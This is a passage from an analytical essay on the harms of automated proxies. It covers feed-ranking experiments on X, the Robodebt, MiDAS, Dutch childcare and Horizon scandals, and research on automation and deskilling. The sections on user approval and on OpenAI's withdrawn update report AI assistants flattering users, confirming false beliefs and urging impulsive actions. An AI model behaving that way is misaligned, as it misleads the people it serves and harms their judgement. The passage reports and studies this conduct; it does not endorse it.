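In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of X users during the 2024 American election campaign. Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, some saw far fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and others saw more. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds had not changed, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. These changes are small on that scale,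 though the researchers compare each to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. They did not test whether the changes lasted.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more with the platform and shifted towards more conservative views on several issues. The move did not measurably change their partisan hostility or their satisfaction with life.

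Both results can be true, because Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of one kind of post, while a chronological feed still contains any hostile posts from the accounts a user follows. The experiments suggest that hostile posts affect people, but that engagement ranking may add too few of them to make a lasting difference. The case that feeds optimised for engagement polarise a country is therefore weaker than Milli and colleagues' results alone would suggest.

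Gauthier and colleagues did find one effect that bears on whether people can easily leave. Switching to the algorithmic feed changed users' political views, but switching it off did not change them back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following in the chronological feed. A change in political opinion does not in itself harm a basic need, and people may be glad of it, but the finding means that turning off a ranking system may not undo its effects.

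Moving hostile posts down the feed may also cost the platform little. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant fall in time spent, likes or reposts when they did this, though a larger study might detect a small one. In their data, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a company could remove much of the hostility without losing much of the engagement it sells to advertisers.

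### User approval as a proxy for good advice

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's ratings. In a common method, people compare or rate answers, and the company trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict their ratings. The company then adjusts the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Users' approval, or a prediction of it, serves as a proxy for whether an answer was good for them. Because these ratings mostly capture what someone thinks at the time, a person who has just received bad advice may rate it highly.

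In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm to users in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study focused on a need close to autonomy. The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about the world are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a conversation what someone valued or did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm.

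They distinguished three kinds of distortion. Reality distortion could occur when the assistant encouraged a false belief, for example by agreeing that a user's colleagues and the intelligence services were conspiring against him. Value judgement distortion could occur when a user let the assistant decide what was right, such as whether her partner was a bad person. Action distortion could occur when a user handed over personal decisions, as some people did when they asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word.

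Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion. Milder cases were more common, and their frequency varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

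The researchers also found signs that some of the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted in ways that did not fit their values, and some said they regretted sending a message the assistant had written. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report how its advice turned out. All the figures are approximate because another version of Claude classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

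Sharma and colleagues measured user approval in a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where the distortion had affected their value judgements or actions, often because they had come to regret it. Ratings seem to reflect only the harms that users notice, and a false belief is hard to notice for the person who holds it.

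This does not prove that people approve of an answer because it is disempowering. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask for help with a painful breakup may be grateful for almost any attention. Some may also want to defer to someone else's judgement.

A bias in raw ratings also does not pass straight into a trained assistant. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the ones that a standard preference model scored highest. This selection did not increase the share of disempowering answers by much, possibly because Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which offset the bias in users' approval. It did not reduce the share by much either.

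### The withdrawal of a flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update gave users' approval more weight by adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the ratings and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

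OpenAI's tests had not stopped the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users instead. Anyone using a proxy could make this mistake. The company had trained the model partly on approval and then checked it partly by approval, so a pleasing but bad answer could pass both times. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on the proxy.

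OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery, but it had not turned the rule into a test that could block a release. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out in Fortune (2025) that its published guide to how its models should behave has a section on the subject.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. The second promise is more useful because it gives weight to evidence from outside the proxy.

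### Whether people would do better

People use bad proxies too. Editors chose headlines to sell newspapers long before social media companies ranked feeds, and many friends give the advice they think will please. Doctors have long used race as a rough proxy for biological differences. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, this contributed to lung disease going undiagnosed in Black patients, and in 2023 a panel of the American Thoracic Society concluded that doctors should stop considering race when they interpret lung tests.

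The objection is good because none of the studies above compared an automated system with people doing the same job. Obermeyer and colleagues compared one algorithm with a better one, Milli and colleagues compared a ranking with chronological order, and Sharma and colleagues made no comparison with human advisers. The results show that these systems fall short of what they could be, but not that nurses, editors or friends would have done better.

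Automation lets a bad proxy affect more people. A doctor who underestimates some patients' needs affects only her own patients, while a cost-based score can affect millions. Doctors also make different errors, so a patient whom one doctor dismisses may get help from another. A second opinion helps much less if both doctors' hospitals use the same score. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges a similar problem with ChatGPT, whose single default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used it each week. A company can also spread a mistake quickly. OpenAI finished releasing its update on the second day, before it understood the update's effects.

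Even without a computer, doctors who followed the same rule about race made the same error in many hospitals at once. Shared rules make errors coincide, and automation makes rules much easier to share and harder for the person applying them to ignore.

The same features can make an automated error easier to find and fix. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the algorithm's scores with patients' records and estimate how many Black patients it would select if it had a different target. Nobody could rerun a thousand doctors' past judgements with one assumption changed. Repairs can also be quick. OpenAI restored its old model in about a day, whereas a medical society that changes a rule still has to persuade doctors to follow it.

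But these advantages depend on who has access to the system and who wants to fix it. Milli and colleagues had to build a browser extension to find out what Twitter was showing people, while Sharma and colleagues could study private conversations because the company that held them was involved. Even when outsiders find a fault, the owner may have little reason to fix it, especially if the proxy brings in money. OpenAI was responding to a fault that its users could see, whereas a patient whose risk score is too low may never learn that she has a score. She is therefore unlikely to complain that she wasn't offered a place in a programme.

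## Why errors in automated public decisions persist

In four public scandals, in Australia, the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, the people harmed knew that something was wrong and many said so, unlike a patient who never learns that she has a risk score. The authorities kept relying on the systems anyway, in Britain for well over a decade. These cases are a good test of P2, the premise that errors persist when the people they harm cannot correct them.

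### Robodebt's averaging error

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, is the best documented of the four because a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), brought thousands of government documents to light. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated process to look for people who had earned more than they declared while on benefits. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces at length the inquiry's overview, which explains how the process worked.

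The department compared the earnings each person had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single figure for a whole year. If the two did not match, it asked the person to explain online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the gap or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights it covered. For any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

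Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. She declares everything correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and averaging spreads it over all 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
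|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared earnings | none | A$1,000 |

To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$425, so over 13 fortnights the system would calculate a debt of A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was in work, but she claimed no benefit in those months, so that error does not reduce the calculated debt.

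Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but the earnings of people on benefits are often irregular. An expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and benefit records but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files most likely to involve an overpayment. If the person could not explain the mismatch, an officer would ask the employer for records showing when the person had earned the money, according to Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. Robodebt was meant to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It also shifted the burden of proof from the department to the person accused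 of owing money.

### Five years of warnings

The department had evidence against averaging before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. The summary does not give the size of the differences, but even small ones mattered because the department planned to demand these amounts from people.

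Late in 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, also advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper for ministers in February 2015 therefore noted that the plan would need new legislation. By March, officials had written a version for Cabinet that did not mention averaging, said no legislation was necessary and claimed that how the department assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it that month.

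The department then ran pilots, in which only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Royal Commission's conclusion that if the full scheme had the same response rate, 60 per cent of its cases would end in debts that were probably wrong. In September 2016, without properly evaluating the pilots, the department expanded from a trial of about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those the online system had processed.

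That summer the newspapers ran many stories about people who had received false debts, including some who first heard of them from debt collectors. They also reported the suicide of a young man. The Royal Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Ministers defended it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry.

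The Ombudsman's inquiry could have ended Robodebt. When he asked for earlier legal advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion but falsely said the department had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. He reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers cited his report as one of their main defences against anyone who questioned the scheme.

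In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had the firm complete it. Two people then challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone that November, about five years after its own lawyers first questioned the practice.

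The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the final settlement. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average. In 2020 it agreed to repay that money and cancel the remaining debts.

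### Michigan, the Netherlands and the Post Office

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, software that compared claims with employers' records and could decide without human involvement that a claimant had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals case, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks, sent questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used, and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The agency charged penalties of up to four times the disputed benefit and took the money from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and concluded that about 93 per cent were wrong.

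The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the scores depended partly on whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that staff who received a high-risk file were not told why it had been rated that way. The authority could then reclaim the whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs, which often left them owing tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry, in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts.

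Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in 1999. Horizon sometimes showed cash shortfalls that did not exist. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover these shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases involving Horizon data. Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule as Horizon was spreading, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not.

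The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) found that some senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. The inquiry also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

### How an error survives complaints

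The four systems did different jobs, but similar practices protected their errors from the people who noticed them.

Officials treated the computer's output as fact when it was often only an inference. A Robodebt notice combined a person's actual earnings for a year with a guess about when they had earned them. Many people who logged on saw the right employer and total, and confirmed both. Nobody warned them that the system would then average the total, which could create a debt they didn't owe. Horizon's shortfalls were even harder to question because they looked like ordinary accounting entries.

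Once officials accept an output as fact, the person it concerns has to disprove it. The Australian department asked people for earnings records from up to five years earlier, though its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed, and some people had moved and never received the letter. A subpostmaster who suspected a software fault had a worse problem, because the evidence was in computer systems that the Post Office and its supplier controlled.

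Automated accusations can cost an agency almost nothing to issue, but may take days to answer. Someone who would have to spend two days chasing former employers to disprove a debt of A$300 might reasonably pay it instead. The Royal Commission thought some people had undoubtedly paid money they did not owe. If officials treat such payments as evidence that the debts were real, making debts harder to challenge will make the system look more accurate.

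A competent member of staff could have corrected many of these errors in a single phone call. But Robodebt's designers needed to keep people away from staff to save money, so they deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. A whistleblower said that officers who handled a case were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence the person had already supplied. The minister's office publicly dismissed the whistleblower's claims as incorrect, but the department added a manual check, which suggested that some of them were right. The software could not make up for the missing judgement. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission describing the automation as "extremely rigid", with rules that allowed only predefined actions.

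The expected savings gave the government a reason not to examine Robodebt too closely. The 2015 budget counted on saving A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt. The estimate assumed that a mismatch usually meant a debt, and that earlier years would yield as much as the best cases already had. Neither assumption was safe. But once the savings were in the budget, stopping the scheme would have created a shortfall, and the government twice extended it to further tax years.

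Senior managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. These were bad measures of whether it was recovering real overpayments, because a person who never received the letter added a completed review and a debt, just like a person who had been overpaid. The department should have been worried that so many people did not reply, but their cases counted as successes on these measures.

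Appeals corrected errors only one at a time. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found 431 cases in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because it rested on averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the laws that might have made it unlawful. The department could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal for a ruling on averaging. Instead, it recalculated each successful appellant's debt from other evidence and continued to average everyone else's income. First-level decisions were not public, so someone with an identical case would not have known about them.

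The department did much the same in the first Federal Court case. Its lawyers said it could either defend averaging before a judge or recalculate the woman's debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, and it chose to recalculate. This makes sense for an organisation that wants to keep its rule, because cancelling the debts of the few people who fight costs far less than losing all the others. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them. It found that each death may have prompted a review of that person's case, but none prompted a proper review of the scheme.

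These appeals show that P2 needs a qualification. Some of the people harmed could correct their own cases but not the rule, which went on producing the same error for others. An appeals process can work well for the people who use it and still leave the system unchanged, unless someone has a duty to look for patterns in the results.

### Blaming the nearest person

When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish developed the idea from accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where the person blamed is usually an operator.

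Subpostmasters fit the description because they operated Horizon every day but could not inspect or change its software. Blaming them also helped to hide errors in the software. When the Post Office decided that a shortfall was theft, it stopped treating the shortfall as evidence of a software error, and each false conviction then seemed to confirm that Horizon had been right.

The comparison fits welfare claimants less well because they did not operate anything, but they were blamed in a similar way. Robodebt's penalty assumed that the person had failed to report a change in income, when often the only sign of this was the averaged income figure itself. Ministers also talked about honest mistakes and welfare fraud together, although the Royal Commission heard that fraud was minuscule. The Commission found that one minister, Alan Tudge, had used a media strategy that discouraged criticism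 and undermined the credibility of people who complained. In the Dutch case, too, parents who had made small mistakes had to convince officials who already suspected them of fraud.

Elish's idea should not excuse people who did have control. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two, both former senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because key admissions they made during its investigation could not be used against them in a criminal court.

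### Whether the automation mattered

Findings like these support the objection that the scandals were political and legal failures in which computers happened to be involved. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, says that people failed to judge what the machine behind Robodebt was capable of, and that the machine itself did not fail.

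There is a lot of truth in this. Averaging is simple division, and it would be just as unlawful if a clerk did it by hand. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when people did not reply. People, not software, hid the legal advice from Cabinet and deceived the Ombudsman.

Automation mainly added volume to Robodebt. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files in a year, and the automated scheme sent out that many notices in a week. An officer who has to ring an employer before raising a debt will discover that the woman in the example had no earnings while she was on benefit. At 20,000 cases a week, those calls become expensive, and the planned savings depended on not making them. The earlier practice therefore allows a rough comparison between an automated system and people doing the same job, and the people did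 better. The comparison is imperfect because the government also changed the rule and the burden of proof when it removed the staff.

In Michigan, automation replaced a judgement about whether claimants meant to deceive. Fraud requires that intent, so a mismatch between two records is not enough to establish it, and an unanswered questionnaire is no evidence of intent. A caseworker might have made the same mistake, but would have had to decide to accuse someone.

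Horizon is the case where the technology was most at fault. It produced false shortfalls and made them hard to trace, whereas a subpostmaster with a paper ledger could have checked the entries for the error. But subpostmasters went to prison only because prosecutors and courts trusted the software.

The objection is most convincing for the Netherlands. The all-or-nothing recoveries came from how officials and judges read the law, and many of the families came under suspicion through investigations that staff themselves had started into childcare agencies. The risk model affected whom the authority checked and may have made that choice look more neutral than it was, but the harsh recoveries could have happened without it.

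If the failures were partly political, technical repairs will not be enough. The Royal Commission recommended clear routes of appeal, published rules and a body to audit automated decisions. Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against averaging as a tribunal member in 2017, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the new safeguards protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm. The 431 tribunal cases support his argument, because people already had a right of appeal and used it successfully.

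### How the scandals ended

Courts, journalists, members of parliament and public inquiries eventually exposed all four errors, though how long this took varied widely.

| System | An early warning | What brought the change |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Claimants' appeals, then a federal lawsuit in April 2015 | The agency stopped fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after almost two years |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers' advice in late 2014 | A Federal Court case and the Solicitor-General's advice, in late 2019 |
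| Dutch childcare benefits | A critical report by the national ombudsman in August 2017 | The highest administrative court dropped its all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019 |
| Horizon | Subpostmasters' complaints from 2000, then a *Computer Weekly* investigation in 2009 | A High Court judgment in December 2019, then an Act of 2024 quashing convictions |

In each case, correcting the errors took pressure from outside the organisation. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. Checks also worked too late in the Netherlands, where the courts that eventually helped parents had for years upheld the rule that ruined them. Subpostmasters had to raise money for a group lawsuit against the state-owned Post Office.

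These cases were also unusually likely to be exposed. Hundreds of thousands of Australians received a letter stating a sum of money, which they could tell a reporter about. An automated system that gives some people a worse service may never produce a document that they could compare with anyone else's. The speed with which these scandals came to light is therefore a poor guide to how quickly less visible errors would be discovered.

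Compensating people has taken longer than exposing the scheme's failures. In November 2020 the Australian government settled a class action over Robodebt for about A$112 million, on top of refunds, and the Federal Court approved the settlement the following June. The Royal Commission then revealed documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. About 125,000 people had registered to share it, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. They can accept a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or seek more by proving their individual losses. Those who choose to prove their losses should all be paid by the end of July 2028,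 more than eight years after the scheme ended.

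## How reliance weakens the people who must take over

When an automated system stops, people have to take over its work. According to P3, relying on the system makes them worse at doing so. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*. She focused mainly on industrial control rooms, where a computer keeps a process steady while an operator watches the displays, but her argument also applies to aircraft, hospitals and software. Researchers have recently begun to test parts of it on people who work with AI.

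### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a process because they regard its operators as inefficient and unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator has to do the rest. Bainbridge points out that the remaining tasks may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about supporting. Usually the operator has to watch the machine and, if it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

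Taking over requires manual skill. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, he makes few adjustments and the process settles quickly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Bainbridge argues that this skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when he takes the controls. Something unusual has probably gone wrong by then, so he needs more skill than on an ordinary day. If the temperature swings, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he is handling it badly.

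The operator must also understand the process well enough to work out a response to a fault he has never seen. People remember what they use often. Bainbridge thinks they gain this understanding only by trying things and seeing what happens, and classroom lessons without practical exercises do little to replace that experience.

Even an operator who has kept his skills needs to know what the plant is currently doing. According to Bainbridge, people who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information.

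Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens, so having them watch the machine all day does not solve the problem. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The machine can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

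Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If the computer works faster and considers more factors than a person can, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet the company may have installed it because managers did not trust human judgement for that job.

A machine that fails only every few years does not keep its operators in practice the way daily failures would. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

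She also reports a concern that the problem could take a generation to appear. The people who supervised the automated plants of her day had once run them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience. Managers could therefore see a plant run well for 15 years and conclude that supervisors need no practice, even though the plant's safety depended on experience that nobody was replacing.

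Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment and few numbers. It explains why skills could fade but leaves open how quickly they do and whether the loss outweighs the benefits of automation.

### When rare faults cost more than frequent ones

A hypothetical plant that people run by hand has 12 faults a year. Each costs only £100,000 because the operators deal with faults every month and fix them quickly. Automation reduces the number to 2, but these are the difficult faults that the machine could not handle.

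| | Faults a year | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Automated, operators still skilled | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Automated, break-even point | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Automated, operators out of practice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

With skilled operators, automation saves 4 units a year compared with working by hand. If lost skill doubles the cost of each fault from 4 to 8, automation costs 4 units a year more. It breaks even when each fault costs 6 units, which is the total cost by hand (12) divided by the number of faults that remain (2).

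The plant could pass that point without anyone noticing. The number of faults would stay at two a year, and managers could easily blame one unusually expensive fault on bad luck. Training might prevent the loss. If simulator practice costing 3 units a year kept the cost of each fault at 4, the yearly total would be 11, still cheaper than working by hand. But while the operators remember their old jobs, the plant can skip the practice and pay only 8, so the training looks like a waste of money.

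Greater reliability raises the break-even point. If the machine had only one fault every two years, each could cost 24 units before working by hand became cheaper. Automation can therefore be worthwhile even if people lose skill, as long as the number of faults falls faster than the cost of each one rises.

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) reviews decades of research on this trade-off. It describes psychologist Chris Wickens's idea of the "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves performance in routine conditions but can lead to more catastrophic results in unusual ones.

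### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings no longer matched, so the autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain rested. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

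France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its final report (2012) that the crew had not recognised the stall. The report noted that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so pilots get little practice at this in their ordinary work. The case fits Bainbridge's account well, since control passed without warning, in unusual conditions, to people who had to work out what was happening while flying the plane.

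Besides lack of practice, the stall warning was a problem. It stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set off the warning. It is unclear whether better-practised pilots would have saved the aircraft. The accident shows how a handover can fail, but not how often handovers fail or how much of the risk comes from lost skill.

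### Accepting a machine's wrong advice

People can take over from a faulty system only if they notice that it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, makes them less likely to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be.

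In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so experience gave them only partial protection.

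These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic. As Sánchez notes, the system made errors far more often than systems in clinical use do, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But a lower error rate may not make people more careful, since Bainbridge's argument suggests that they pay less attention to a system that rarely fails.

An automated system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. Training may not be enough to prevent such errors. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained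 deliberate mistakes. The trial included no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. But an AI system's bad advice can reach many more doctors than a human expert's.

Automation bias is different from losing a skill. A radiologist who accepts a bad suggestion from software may still read the same image correctly when the software is off. To find out whether people have lost skill, researchers have to test them without the software.

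### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual performance measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such tools raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They themselves studied how doctors who regularly use AI perform when it is off.

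Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool for colonoscopies in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and all were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

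The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), said a heavier workload might explain the result, since the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. Advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, were found at nearly the same rate per examination, but they were rare enough that the study could have missed a modest difference.

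A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp measuring 5 millimetres or more.

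| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI, the only statistically significant change from the first phase. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors performed about the same after AI as before it.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, which could explain why the two studies' results differ. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the tool is gone. They also cite research in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI. If the Polish doctors carried that habit into their unaided examinations, they may have searched less widely without losing the ability to recognise a growth.

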